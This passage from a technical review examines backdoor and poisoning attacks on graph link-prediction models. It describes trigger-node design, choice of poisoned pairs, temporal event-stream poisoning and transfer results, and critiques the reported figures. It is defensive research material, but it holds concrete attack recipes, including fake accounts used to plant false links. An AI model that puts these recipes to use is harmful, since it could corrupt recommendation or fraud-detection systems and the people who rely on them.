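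The small loss means the attacker does not need the target's parameters, at least among these models. But all five use a two-layer encoder that averages over neighbours, and four of them are the GAE and its close relatives, so features that push two vectors together in one are likely to do so in the others. The experiment gives little idea of how well a trigger would transfer to a predictor with a different design.

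### Models that learn from random walks

Zheng and colleagues also tested two predictors of a different kind, DeepWalk and node2vec. Both generate random walks by repeatedly stepping from a node to one of its neighbours. They then train a vector for each node, giving similar vectors to nodes that often appear near each other on the walks. A small neural network uses two nodes' vectors to predict whether the nodes are linked. Neither method uses node features, so only the trigger's edges can have an effect.

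| Model and graph | Attack success rate (%) | Clean model's AUC (%) | Attacked model's AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk, Cora | 52.99 | 87.48 | 62.60 |
| DeepWalk, Citeseer | 46.74 | 87.93 | 66.71 |
| DeepWalk, Pubmed | 43.36 | 86.75 | 74.06 |
| node2vec, Cora | 53.27 | 86.68 | 64.76 |
| node2vec, Citeseer | 44.89 | 85.11 | 74.43 |
| node2vec, Pubmed | 45.21 | 88.48 | 73.95 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude from the average success rate of 47.74% that the attack also works on models that are not graph neural networks. The AUC figures make this doubtful. The attack lowered these models' AUC by between 11 and 25 points, and an AUC of 62.6% is not far above the 50% of random guessing. A model this badly damaged may predict links between many unlinked pairs even without the trigger. Flipping a coin for each pair would produce a success rate of 50%. The results don't include the attacked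 models' predictions for the same pairs with the trigger removed, which are needed to distinguish a backdoor from general damage.

Adding trigger edges after training also has no effect on DeepWalk or node2vec until someone reruns the walks and retrains the vectors, because these methods learn each node's vector directly instead of computing it from the current graph. The description of the experiment does not include this retraining. If the trigger edges were already in place during training, the test measured something closer to poisoning. In either case the attack was not hidden, because anyone who checked the model on ordinary links would have seen that it had become much worse.

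### Creating links but not removing them

Link-Backdoor can make the model predict a link that doesn't exist, but Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot make the model miss a real link. An attacker could not use it, for example, to hide the connection between two accounts in the same fraud ring.

The loss function would allow it, since the attacker could simply set T to 0. The difficulty probably lies in the way the encoder mixes vectors. A push t at both ends adds a positive term, t · t, to the inner product. To break a link, the attacker would need to push the two vectors in opposite directions, which gives

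(z_u + t) · (z_v − t) = z_u · z_v + t · (z_v − z_u) − t · t

Two new nodes, one attached to u and the other to v, could in principle do this, but their effects partly cancel if the encoder's input already has an edge between u and v. Each new node is then only two steps from the opposite end of that edge, so it changes both vectors instead of just one. The attacker cannot delete the edge, because Link-Backdoor changes only edges that involve a new node.

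## Can one added node, or correctly labelled data, plant the backdoor?

Link-Backdoor requires the attacker to train a model, compute gradients, design a small subgraph and record false links. Three later attacks each drop or simplify part of this. Sun and colleagues use the same added node for every poisoned pair and compute no gradients. *Homophily-Guided Backdoor Attacks on GNN-Based Link Prediction* gives each pair its own added node, with features similar to those of nearby nodes. *Clean-label backdoor attack on link prediction task* (Mo, Xu and Xing, 2025) leaves the link status of every poisoned pair unchanged.

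### One shared node with rare features

Sun and colleagues first posted their attack in 2024 and revised it in 2025. It assumes that features are binary, as in Cora. The attacker counts how many of the graph's N nodes have each feature j,

αⱼ = X₁ⱼ + X₂ⱼ + … + X_Nⱼ

and creates a trigger node that has the k features with the smallest counts and no others. The idea comes from work on graph classifiers, where rare substructures had proved more effective as triggers than common ones.

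The attacker then chooses which unlinked pairs to poison. Each pair's score is the number of features its two nodes have between them:

Score(u, v) = Σⱼ Xᵤⱼ + Σⱼ Xᵥⱼ

The attacker takes the pairs with the lowest scores, connects the trigger node to both nodes in each pair, and records the pair as linked. Nodes with few features add little to the encoder's averages, so the trigger's features should stand out more.

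An invented graph of four papers and five words shows both steps:

| Paper | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Word 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Count | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | |

With k = 2, the trigger node contains words 3 and 5. If none of the papers are linked, the attacker poisons B and D first, because their score of 3 is the lowest. A and C score 6 and come last.

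The attacker needs no surrogate model for this, only the training graph's edges and features.

The rare words probably also help keep the backdoor hidden. Each word has its own row in the encoder's first weight matrix, W₀. If few papers contain a word, changing its row has little effect on most papers' vectors. Training can therefore associate that row with "linked" without much harm to other predictions.

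At a poisoning rate of 1% of nodes, the attacker poisons 27 pairs on Cora. If no paper appears in two pairs, the trigger node gains 54 neighbours, while the average paper in Cora has about four.

The true number could be much lower, because the lowest-scoring pairs may reuse the same few papers. Eight papers form 28 pairs, so in the extreme case the trigger node would have only eight neighbours. Nearly every pair of those eight papers would then have a false link, which would also look odd.

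The table gives the attack success rates on Cora from these tests, which predate 2025.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned pairs | ASR, GAE (%) | ASR, ARVGA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 5 | 95.39 | 74.82 |
| 1% | 27 | 99.00 | 88.16 |
| 5% | 135 | 99.76 | 94.72 |

Neither model lost any AUC at these rates, and the largest drop for any model on the four graphs tested was 0.76 points. Surprisingly, five false links among more than 5,400 real ones are enough for a 95% success rate. This may be partly because a shared neighbour already raises a link's score in a clean model. Sun and colleagues do not report how often a clean model predicts a link when the trigger node is attached.

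Triggers with more words also succeeded more often. On Cora, increasing the trigger size from 0.2% of the vocabulary (about three words) to 5% (about 72) raised the success rate from 94.31% to 99.66% against the GAE, and from 66.48% to 99.22% against ARVGA. ARVGA was thus more sensitive to the number of words than to the number of poisoned pairs. This fits a push at both ends, where the added term t · t grows with the square of the push.

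Choosing pairs by score made little difference on Cora and Citeseer, where Sun and colleagues say most pairs have few features anyway, but it helped much more on the larger CS and Physics graphs. With the scoring rule and a 1% rate, the attack succeeded at least 93.7% of the time against every model on CS and Physics, where Link-Backdoor had often failed.

However, some of the CS results look like a copying error. At a 5% rate, three of the four models have the same success rate on CS as on Citeseer to two decimal places, and the fourth differs by 0.01. Two of the four AUC changes are also identical. Two graphs of such different sizes are very unlikely to produce these matches by chance. The results at 1%, which Sun and colleagues use to compare their attack with Link-Backdoor, don't have this problem.

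### A separate bridge node for each pair

The homophily-guided attack, published in September 2025, addresses two weaknesses of the shared trigger node. A node joined to every poisoned pair can have far more neighbours than usual, and its rare words make it unlike all of them. The attacker instead creates a new node, called a bridge node, for each poisoned pair, joins it only to the two nodes in that pair, and gives it features common in that part of the graph. This exploits homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to resemble each other.

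A bridge node also influences its neighbours more than a shared trigger node does, because the encoder's averaging weight, 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), is larger for nodes with few links. Here d is a node's number of links, including its self-link. Suppose the target paper has four neighbours, so its d is 6 once the trigger is attached. A shared trigger node with 54 neighbours from training and two new ones has a d of 57, which gives a weight of 0.054. A bridge node has a d of 3 and a weight of 0.236, more than four times as much. Training can offset the shared node's disadvantage by giving its rare words larger weights, which may be why Sun and colleagues still measured higher success rates at higher poisoning rates.

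To choose the bridge node's features, the attacker collects the two target nodes and all their neighbours, and counts how many of these nodes have each feature. If c is the count for one feature and c_max is the highest count for any feature, the bridge node receives that feature with probability

P = max( log(1 + c) / log(1 + c_max), 0.3 )

If no node in the group has the feature, P is zero. The logarithm stops the commonest features from dominating, and the floor of 0.3 gives every feature in the group a reasonable chance. The paper illustrates this with a group of ten nodes and six features:

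| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes with the feature | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability for the bridge node | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0 |

The disguise is imperfect because the bridge node's features are typical of the area, but it tends to have too many of them. In this example, the ten nodes have 2.4 features each on average, while the bridge node would have about 3.4 on average. The difference grows when neighbours have less in common. If the nodes were ten papers with no words in common, the floor alone would give the bridge node at least three times as many words as the average paper.

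The attacker also chooses pairs differently from Sun and colleagues, who pick those with the fewest features. Here the attacker trains a surrogate GAE on the clean graph and picks the unlinked pairs with the lowest predicted link probabilities. The argument is that the target model must learn a strong rule about the trigger to accept links it would otherwise reject.

The poisoning rate is 1% of the training edges, which is about 46 pairs on Cora and 2,100 on Physics. An attack that adds one bridge node per pair therefore needs about 46 new nodes on Cora and 2,100 on Physics, while the single-node attack adds only one node to either graph.

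*Homophily-Guided Backdoor Attacks on GNN-Based Link Prediction* reports tests of this attack, as well as the single-node attack and Link-Backdoor, on five graphs. The success rates below are averages over the GAE, VGAE, ARGA and ARVGA models.

| Graph | Average neighbours per node | Link-Backdoor (%) | Single node (%) | Bridge nodes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 2.8 | 82.8 | 91.6 | 93.2 |
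| Cora | 4.0 | 80.3 | 90.3 | 92.7 |
| Pubmed | 4.5 | 77.8 | 90.1 | 91.9 |
| CS | 8.9 | 58.7 | 77.2 | 83.1 |
| Physics | 14.4 | 41.4 | 66.7 | 78.3 |

Bridge nodes had the highest success rate in every test, and the AUC of the attacked models fell by at most 1.63 points. The success rate of bridge nodes was nearly 12 points higher than that of the single node on Physics, but only about two points higher on the three sparser graphs, which is roughly the size of the variation between runs.

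All three attacks became less successful as the graphs became denser. This again fits the encoder's averaging weights, because a bridge node's weight falls from 0.236 when the target has four neighbours to 0.144 when it has fourteen.

The single-node results in the 2025 tests are much lower than those of Sun and colleagues. Against the GAE on Physics, the success rate was 64.67%, compared with 99.94% in the earlier work. The newer paper describes the single-node attack as choosing its pairs at random. If its tests did so, they left out the scoring rule, which helps most on CS and Physics. The tests also used larger encoders, with 128 and 64 numbers per node instead of 32 and 16.

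### Why the bridge nodes work

In further tests on Citeseer, giving the bridge nodes random features lowered the success rate by an average of 10.4 points, to between 82% and 83%. The paper cites this as evidence that features need to match the neighbourhood. But the random bridge nodes had only as many features as an average node, and the sampling method usually produces more, so the drop could come partly from having fewer features. Raising the floor from 0.10 to 0.40, which adds features, increased the GAE's success rate from 91.50% to 93.68%. A better comparison would give the random bridge nodes the same number of features as the sampled ones.

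Choosing pairs at random instead of by low probability was only 2.15 points worse on average, so an attacker could skip the probability-based selection and the surrogate model it requires.

Poisoning the training data also contributed surprisingly little. When the attacker left the training data alone and added bridge nodes only at prediction time, the success rate was about 5 to 9 points lower across the five graphs. This would be an evasion attack, which keeps most of the success without the risk of tampering with training data.

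The trigger's design suggests why. Each bridge node has different features, so the model has no fixed signature to memorise. The main thing the poisoned pairs have in common is that each has a new neighbour resembling both nodes in the pair, which already makes a clean model more likely to predict a link. The single node's rare words are closer to a true backdoor trigger, because the model would be unlikely to associate them with links without training on the poisoned data.

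The attack also worked with other encoders on Citeseer. With the GAE's decoder, it succeeded 96.60% of the time against a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The rate was 92.60% with three rounds of averaging instead of two, and 85.60% with GraphSAGE. The paper attributes the lower rate to GraphSAGE's sampling of each node's neighbours, which weakens the effect of any one neighbour.

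### Attacks that leave the labels alone

The single-node and homophily-guided attacks both add false links to the graph, which may be the hardest step for an outsider. An attacker on a social network can create a profile and try to befriend two strangers, but cannot make those strangers befriend each other. A seller can create fake customers in a shop, but cannot make a real customer buy a blender.

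In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds triggers to the training data but leaves the labels correct. Mo and colleagues attach a trigger subgraph to a pair of nodes and label the pair by whether it is already linked. To teach the model to associate the trigger with a link, the attacker would attach it to pairs that already have an edge. After training, the attacker would attach the trigger to an unlinked pair and expect the model to predict a link.

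When the training data is correctly labelled, the model may not learn the trigger, because it can predict the link without it. Two papers that really are linked often have similar words and shared neighbours, and the encoder's input usually includes the edge between them.

*Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* measured this problem on node classifiers in 2026. It tested three existing attacks, adapted to poison only nodes that already had the attacker's label, and a fourth attack designed for clean labels. With 100 poisoned nodes on Pubmed, the four attacks had success rates between 22.2% and 71.1%. Tripling the number of poisoned nodes raised none of these rates by more than one percentage point.

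The tests also estimated which nodes most influenced the models' predictions for poisoned nodes. On Cora, trigger nodes made up only 12% to 42% of the three most influential nodes, so the models relied mostly on ordinary neighbours.

One remedy is to poison examples that a clean model predicts poorly. In *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, the attacker trains a clean model and picks nodes that have the desired label but for which the model gives that label a low probability without strongly predicting another. The attacker also trains the trigger to influence the prediction more than the node's ordinary neighbours do. The equivalent for link prediction would be to attach triggers to real links to which a clean model assigns a low probability.

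Mo and colleagues try to make the trigger more effective by optimising its nodes' features, using the model's gradients and the similarity between the trigger nodes and other nodes in the graph. In tests on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, their highest success rate was 97.69%, at a poisoning rate of 5%. This suggests that false links are not essential. But because this is their best result, it does not show how reliable the attack is, and it is not directly comparable with the averages for bridge nodes.

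Clean labels may also hinder attacks less in link prediction than in node classification. Attaching a trigger to both nodes in a pair can make their vectors more similar, even in a model that never learned to recognise the trigger. A clean-label attack could therefore succeed often without planting much of a backdoor. Researchers would need to test this by attaching the same optimised trigger to node pairs in a clean model.

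In principle, an attacker could also use clean labels to hide real links, by attaching triggers to unlinked pairs so that the model associates the trigger with "not linked". Randomly sampling unlinked pairs for training would make this difficult, because the sample would leave out nearly all of the attacker's examples.

### Access, traces and cost

The three attacks require different things of the attacker. The Cora results use a 1% poisoning rate for both the single-node and bridge-node attacks, but the two rates have different denominators.

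| | Single node | Bridge nodes | Clean label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model the attacker needs | None | A surrogate to choose pairs | A model that supplies gradients |
| Nodes added to Cora's training data | 1 | About 46 | Trigger subgraphs |
| False links in Cora's training data | 27 | About 46 | None |
| Main computation | Counting features | Training the surrogate and sampling features | Optimising the trigger's features |
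| Likely visible trace | One node with many neighbours and only rare words | Many new nodes that each join two dissimilar nodes | Added subgraphs around real links |

Adding a single node takes the least effort, but the node is easy to spot. Its many neighbours would not prove tampering, since real networks also contain some highly connected nodes. A paper node containing only the rarest words in the vocabulary would be much more suspicious, and deleting it would remove the trigger from every poisoned pair.

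In a plot of the Citeseer vectors, the bridge nodes were scattered among ordinary nodes rather than grouped in a separate cluster. Simpler checks might still find them, such as looking for nodes with two neighbours and unusually many features. The false links may be easier to spot than the bridge nodes, because the attacker chooses pairs that seem unlikely to be linked, and these usually have little in common.

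Bridge nodes could need the least access of the three if the attacker chose pairs at random. Only the surrogate uses the whole graph, since sampling a bridge node's features requires only the two target nodes and their neighbours. Choosing pairs at random would lower the success rate on Citeseer by about two points. Someone who could see a few public profiles and their friends would have enough information to build the trigger, but would still need a way to record the false links.

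An attacker might avoid that last problem by creating both nodes in each poisoned pair. Fake accounts with almost empty profiles would satisfy the single-node attack's rule for choosing pairs, and the attacker could link them to each other freely. On a graph the size of Cora, this would take up to 54 extra accounts at a poisoning rate of 1%. Sun and colleagues poison only pairs of existing nodes, so their results do not show whether a backdoor learned from fake accounts would also work on real ones.

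## How are links attacked in graphs that change over time?

Link-Backdoor, the single-node attack and the bridge-node attack all treat the graph as fixed, so a purchase from five years ago counts as much as one from this morning. Many real systems record when each connection happened and use that history to predict the next ones. An attacker targeting such a system has to choose when to add false links as well as where, and later activity may cancel their effect.

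### Snapshots and event streams

Temporal graph data comes in two formats. A discrete-time dynamic graph is a series of snapshots, each containing the links from a fixed period, such as a day. A model for this format takes the last T snapshots as input and predicts every link in the next one. *A Hybrid TGN-SEAL Model for Dynamic Graph Link Prediction* (2026) defines a continuous-time dynamic graph as a stream of timestamped events, such as the addition or deletion of an edge. Attack papers mostly consider one kind of event, an interaction between nodes u and v at time t, written (u, v, t). A model for this format uses past events to estimate whether two given nodes will interact at a given time.

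Suppose Ana emails Ben at 9:02, 9:40 and 17:10. A simple daily snapshot records one link from Ana to Ben, while a stream records three events. *TGB-Seq Benchmark* (2025) points out that snapshots can be converted to a stream without losing information. Converting a stream to daily snapshots discards the number, order and spacing of each day's events. An attacker who targets a stream therefore has to give every false event a believable time, whereas one who targets snapshots only has to choose the day.

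### Building a trigger across snapshots

Dyn-Backdoor targets the snapshot format, and Chen and colleagues present it as the first backdoor attack on dynamic link prediction. Its trigger is a sequence of T small subgraphs, one per snapshot. The attacker can use it to make the model miss a link it would otherwise predict, or predict one it otherwise would not.

The attacker needs more access than in Link-Backdoor. They can read part of the training data, change links between existing nodes, and obtain gradients from the target model while it trains. In an email network, changing links could mean deleting or forging messages between other people.

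The design borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network generates candidates and a second one evaluates them. Here the second network is the link predictor under attack. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. As in Link-Backdoor, the attacker first trains the link predictor normally, here for 100 passes over the data.
2. A generator outputs a table with T rows, one per snapshot, and N columns, one per node. The generator contains an LSTM, a neural network that carries information from one step of a sequence to the next, so the trigger can develop over time. A final sigmoid makes each entry easy to convert into a link or a missing link.
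3. The attacker computes how strongly each entry affects the loss, ranks the entries by the absolute size of this gradient, and keeps the top m.
4. The attacker inserts the shortened trigger into the data, measures the loss, and uses it to update the generator's weights.
5. Repeating steps 2 to 4 produces a set of candidate triggers, and the attacker chooses the one with the lowest loss.
6. The chosen trigger goes into the training data. The attacker optimises it again at intervals as training continues, and adds it to the model's input at prediction time.

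The generator's input, which Chen and colleagues call "noise", is all zeros, so the triggers differ from one round to the next only because the generator's weights change.

The limit on the trigger's size is

m = t · N · T

where t is a ratio that the attacker chooses, not a time. On a company email network with 167 people, a ratio of 0.05 and an assumed history of ten snapshots give 0.05 × 167 × 10 = 83.5, so the attacker may change 83 entries, or about eight per snapshot. A ratio of 0.03 allows 50.

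This limit grows with the number of nodes, regardless of how many links they have. In the largest network tested, which has 2,029 people, it allows 1,014 changes, while the average person has about 39 links in the entire 575-day record. Each row of the trigger has the same shape as one person's list of possible contacts, so using the full allowance could make that person far more active than anyone around them.

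### The combined loss

The loss that the attacker minimises has two parts:

L = L_atk + β · L_r

L_atk is the average squared error used in Link-Backdoor, computed here over snapshot sequences, with the attacker's target value set to 0 to hide a link and 1 to invent one. L_r is the squared error over the whole predicted snapshot. Chen and colleagues set β to 0.5, so L_r counts half as much as L_atk.

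Suppose an attacker wants to hide a link and tries each of two candidate triggers on two sequences. The probabilities and values of L_r are invented.

| | Trigger A | Trigger B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the target link | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.3 |
| L_atk | 0.025 | 0.065 |
| L_r | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| L_atk + 0.5 · L_r | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The attacker chooses trigger B. Trigger A hides the link better, but it does more damage to the other predictions.

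L_r is computed on sequences that contain the trigger, so it protects stealth less directly than it seems to. It penalizes triggers that worsen the rest of the forecast while they are present. The model has to learn to predict clean sequences accurately from the clean sequences that remain in the training data.

### Results on four networks

In 2021, Chen and colleagues tested the attack on four networks. Radoslaw contains the emails of 167 employees of a manufacturing company, and Contact records four days of encounters between 274 people carrying wireless devices. Fb-forum contains the activity of 899 students on an online forum, and DNC links 2,029 people in the leaked emails of the US Democratic National Committee. The five target models, DDNE, DynAE, DynRNN, DynAERNN and E-LSTM-D, are neural networks that encode recent snapshots of a network and decode them into the next one.

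There were 100 target links, 50 to hide and 50 to invent. They were chosen so that the clean model gave each link to be hidden a probability above 0.9 and each link to be invented a probability below 0.1. This way, mistakes that the clean model already makes don't count as successes for the attack.

The attack success rate (ASR) is defined differently here than on fixed graphs. For each target link, Chen and colleagues take the snapshots that the clean model predicts correctly and calculate the share that the attack turns into errors, then average these shares across links to get the ASR. Suppose the clean model predicts one link correctly in eight snapshots, and the attack causes errors in all eight. For a second link, the clean model is correct in ten snapshots, and the attack causes errors in four. The shares are 100% and 40%, so the ASR is 70%, although the attack controlled only one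 of the two links throughout.

The number that matters depends on the attacker's purpose. A seller may be satisfied if a shop recommends the blender on some days, but someone hiding a connection between two fraudulent accounts needs the model to miss it every time.

Chen and colleagues compared Dyn-Backdoor with a random trigger, a trigger built from the gradients of a single training pass, and a version of Dyn-Backdoor that generates its trigger only once. They report that Dyn-Backdoor had success rates above 90% against leading models, with AUC on clean data close to the clean model's. When hiding links, it beat the other attacks in every combination of model and network except DynRNN on DNC, where it succeeded 45.50% of the time and the simpler single-pass gradient attack succeeded 97.00% of the time.

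They suggest that the generator struggles to find good triggers on DNC because the network is large and sparse. The generator's output table has about twelve times as many columns on DNC as on Radoslaw. The gradient attack's result shows that the generator missed an effective trigger. The generator's added complexity is therefore not always worthwhile, and an attacker could try the gradient method first with little effort.

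Inventing links was generally easier than hiding them, even though Chen and colleagues limited the trigger ratio to 0.03 for inventing links and 0.05 for hiding them. The success rate for inventing links reached 100% against DDNE on Radoslaw and E-LSTM-D on Fb-forum. To hide a link, the trigger has to outweigh the pair's other contacts and history, which usually support the prediction, while two strangers have little history to outweigh.

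Unlike Dyn-Backdoor, Link-Backdoor cannot hide links, probably because the two attacks differ in both the models they target and the attacker's powers. The five snapshot models compute scores with learned weights, which, unlike a graph autoencoder's inner product, can turn the same change in both nodes' embeddings into a lower score. The Dyn-Backdoor attacker can also remove links around the target pair. Even a clean model might stop predicting the link after those removals, so successful hiding is weak evidence of a backdoor unless someone tests the trigger on a clean model.

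### Designing the trigger on another model

Chen and colleagues also designed triggers on one model and used them against another. The table gives the percentage success rates on Radoslaw, first for hiding links and then for inventing them. Rows show the model used to design the trigger, and columns show the model attacked.

| Designed on | DDNE | DynAE | DynRNN | DynAERNN | E-LSTM-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
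| DDNE | 100 / 99.83 | 94.66 / 88.36 | 92.21 / 97.65 | 26.91 / 71.32 | 43.60 / 67.31 |
| DynAE | 99.15 / 99.08 | 99.96 / 95.68 | 91.70 / 96.56 | 26.82 / 47.07 | 25.49 / 52.31 |
| DynRNN | 97.80 / 98.70 | 95.00 / 74.01 | 97.19 / 98.35 | 41.93 / 55.04 | 23.98 / 60.07 |
| DynAERNN | 84.97 / 97.10 | 36.16 / 82.07 | 53.59 / 95.02 | 63.40 / 72.58 | 14.62 / 62.03 |
| E-LSTM-D | 95.43 / 96.96 | 73.07 / 85.91 | 85.33 / 96.97 | 34.34 / 64.97 | 74.99 / 91.36 |

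When the attack was tested on the model it was designed on, the average success rate was 87.1% for hiding links and 91.6% for inventing them. On other models, the averages fell to 61.8% and 79.4%. Link-Backdoor's drop was less than three points in the same kind of test, but most of the models in that test were closely related. The larger drop here suggests that an attacker who cannot inspect the target model still needs to know roughly how it works.

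The attack's success depended more on the model being attacked than on the model used to design the trigger. Triggers designed on other models hid links from DDNE 94% of the time on average, but only 33% of the time from DynAERNN and 27% from E-LSTM-D. Even a trigger designed on DynAERNN hid links from it only 63.40% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that the additional layers in DynAERNN and E-LSTM-D disperse the information that guides the trigger.

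The paper's text gives a success rate of 63% for triggers transferred from DDNE to DynAERNN, but its table gives 26.91%. The table also lists a loss of 73.09%, which is consistent with 26.91%, so the 63% in the text is probably the result for triggers both made and tested on DynAERNN.

### How an event-stream model scores a link

More recent attacks mostly target models that read event streams. The standard example is the Temporal Graph Network (TGN), which keeps a memory vector s for each node as a summary of its past interactions. When u and v interact, TGN assembles a message for u:

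m_u = [ s_u, s_v, cos(ω · Δt + φ), e_uv ]

The message contains both nodes' memories, an encoding of the time Δt since u's last update, and any features e of the event, such as a payment's amount. The model learns ω and φ. A small network called a gated recurrent unit combines the message with u's old memory to produce u's new memory, and v's memory changes the same way. To score a pair, TGN computes a vector for each node from its own state and the states of the nodes it has interacted with. A classifier then turns the two vectors into a probability.

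One false event therefore changes two memories, and later events pass the changes on to other nodes. Genuine events also keep rewriting the affected memories. In *LoReTTA*, Pal, Bachina and colleagues (2025) argue that static attacks are ineffective on event streams because old changes quickly lose influence and the attacker cannot see future events.

### Adding events that should not happen

Lee, Lee and Shin (2023), in *Spear and Shield*, developed a poisoning attack called T-SPEAR that lowers a model's accuracy in general. It has no trigger and no target pair. The attacker trains a surrogate TGN, uses it to find pairs that are very unlikely to interact, and adds interactions between them to the data before the target model trains. Four constraints make the false events harder to notice:

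- Their number is at most a fixed share of the number of real events.
- Their times follow the distribution of the real events' times.
- Both nodes must have appeared in a recent window of events.
- No node may take part in too many of them.

The last constraint affects how the attacker picks pairs. Suppose the lowest scores are 0.01 for A–B, 0.02 for A–C and 0.03 for C–D. Taking the lowest two would use A twice. T-SPEAR instead applies the Hungarian algorithm, which matches nodes one to one with the lowest total score. Here it selects A–B and C–D.

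Lee and colleagues measured the damage with the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). For each real event in the test data, the model ranks the true partner against 100 random alternatives. The true partner scores 1 if it ranks first, 1/2 if second and 1/5 if fifth, and the MRR is the average of these scores over all the events. Papers usually report it multiplied by 100.

The tests used four datasets: edits to Wikipedia pages, students' activity on online courses (MOOC), messages between students (UCI), and ratings between Bitcoin traders. There were 30% as many false events as real ones. The table shows the MRR of four models on two of these datasets, with no attack, with random false events, and with T-SPEAR.

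| Model | MOOC: clean | Random | T-SPEAR | Bitcoin: clean | Random | T-SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGN | 61.8 | 55.4 | 48.2 | 48.3 | 48.0 | 45.2 |
| JODIE | 37.4 | 23.8 | 22.8 | 34.6 | 31.4 | 28.9 |
| TGAT | 11.8 | 10.2 | 9.3 | 21.8 | 18.6 | 17.1 |
| DySAT | 18.4 | 14.5 | 14.3 | 84.7 | 79.0 | 78.8 |

Across all four datasets, T-SPEAR reduced MRR by 18.9% on average, and random events reduced it by 14.7%. Most of the damage came from the quantity of false data, and choosing the false events carefully added only about four points. For DySAT, which takes snapshots of the graph as input, that choice made almost no difference. On the Bitcoin dataset, simply joining nodes with low PageRank (a measure of a node's importance in the network) damaged JODIE and TGAT slightly more than T-SPEAR did.

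Lee and colleagues say the attack works particularly well on TGN and JODIE because false events distort their node memories. The results only partly support this. JODIE lost 39% of its MRR on MOOC, but TGN lost 22%, about the same as DySAT and TGAT, which have no node memory. On Bitcoin, TGAT lost the most.

The attack also assumes that the attacker can see the entire dataset and add false events to the training, validation and test periods. The test scores only genuine events, but the history the model uses to predict them includes false ones. Some of the measured damage could therefore come from misleading input at prediction time (evasion) rather than from what the model learned in training.

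### Poisoning only the training period

LoReTTA removes this ambiguity by changing only the training data, and it needs no surrogate model. The attacker first ranks the training events by a simple measure of importance, such as the number of connections their nodes have, and deletes the highest-ranked ones. In some versions, the attacker instead deletes events at times when the nodes' relative importance shifts sharply.

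The attacker then replaces each deleted event with a false one between two nodes that have never interacted but were both active around that time. The replacements preserve each node's number of interactions. If the attacker deletes events between A and B and between C and D, adding A–D and C–B leaves all four nodes with their old totals. Someone who monitored only the number of interactions per node would see nothing unusual.

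Pal and colleagues tested LoReTTA on Wikipedia, MOOC, UCI and the emails of the energy company Enron, against the same four models as Lee and colleagues. At a perturbation rate of 30%, they report an average MRR reduction of 29.47%. The largest reduction they report for each dataset is 15.6% for Enron, 28.8% for UCI, 31.5% for Wikipedia and 42.0% for MOOC. The mean of these four numbers is 29.475%, so the reported average may include only the largest reduction for each dataset. The MOOC results cover only TGN and JODIE, because the other two models ran out of memory.

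In these comparisons, LoReTTA did more damage than T-SPEAR, which Pal and colleagues also restricted to the training data. The 18.9% that Lee and colleagues measured for T-SPEAR can't be fairly compared with LoReTTA's average, because it includes the effect of false events in the later periods. On Wikipedia, only deleting events did as much harm as LoReTTA or slightly more. Pal and colleagues suggest that LoReTTA's false links between unrelated topics accidentally helped the model to generalise.

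Seeing more of the training data did not reliably help the attacker. On Wikipedia, TGN's clean MRR was 80.5. An attacker who ranked events for deletion by their nodes' connections lowered it to 60.8 with access to 20% of the training data, but only to 67.1 with access to 80%. Deleting events at random lowered it to about 62.6 in both cases, so the ranking made the attack less effective at 80% access. The most effective attack in this test looked for sharp shifts in importance and lowered MRR to 57.2 with access to 20% of the data.

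LoReTTA requires less information and computation than T-SPEAR, but the attacker must be able to delete existing links, which outsiders can rarely do. A fake customer, for example, can add purchases to a shop's records but cannot delete other customers' purchases. An insider or a company that prepares the data could add and delete records.

Jeon, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults*, also add and delete training events, but they concentrate on a small set of influential nodes. Their High Impact Attack looks for nodes that connect different parts of the graph and nodes whose number of links d is growing quickly:

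Δd(t) = ( d(t) − d(t − Δt) ) / Δt

An account that went from 5 links to 19 in a week has a growth rate of 2 links per day, while one that went from 400 to 407 has a rate of 1 link per day. The faster-growing account gets the higher score because it is more likely to matter for future predictions. Around the selected nodes, the attacker deletes links that are likely according to a surrogate TGN and adds links that are unlikely. In tests on five datasets and the same four models, the attack reduced MRR by up to 35.55%. This is a maximum, so it does not show that the attack is stronger on average than LoReTTA.

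### Lasting damage and missing triggers

Real events gradually erase an attack's effect. *MemFreezing* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counters this by adding fake nodes or edges that push node memories into a stable state in which they barely respond to new events. The affected nodes stay in this state and spread it to their neighbours as the graph grows. The attacker does not need to know future events, and the model's performance stays lower across several tasks.

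Node memory complicates the distinction between evasion and poisoning. In a fixed-graph model, an attack after training affects predictions only while the input remains altered. In TGN, a false event can keep affecting predictions through the memories it changed, even if the model's weights stay the same. Rebuilding the memories from a clean event log would remove this damage, but not a backdoor in the weights.

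T-SPEAR, LoReTTA, the High Impact Attack and MemFreezing all degrade accuracy without a trigger. They would not help a seller who wants one particular product recommended to one particular customer. Sharma, Trivedi and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Dynamics-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Discrete-Time Dynamic Graph Models*, also attack snapshot models without a trigger, and constrain the attack to preserve the way the graph normally changes. There seems to be no published work yet on link backdoors for event streams, and Dyn-Backdoor does not directly apply to them because its trigger has no timestamps within a snapshot.

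A backdoor in an event stream could in principle use a timing pattern as its trigger, because TGN encodes the time between a node's updates. For example, a fake account could contact the two target nodes exactly 17 minutes apart. Genuine events between those contacts would alter the nodes' memories and might obscure the pattern. The pattern would also have to recur often enough in training for the model to learn it, which might make it conspicuous. Nobody appears to have tested whether a model could learn such a pattern despite the genuine events without the pattern becoming too conspicuous.

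### Facts with dates

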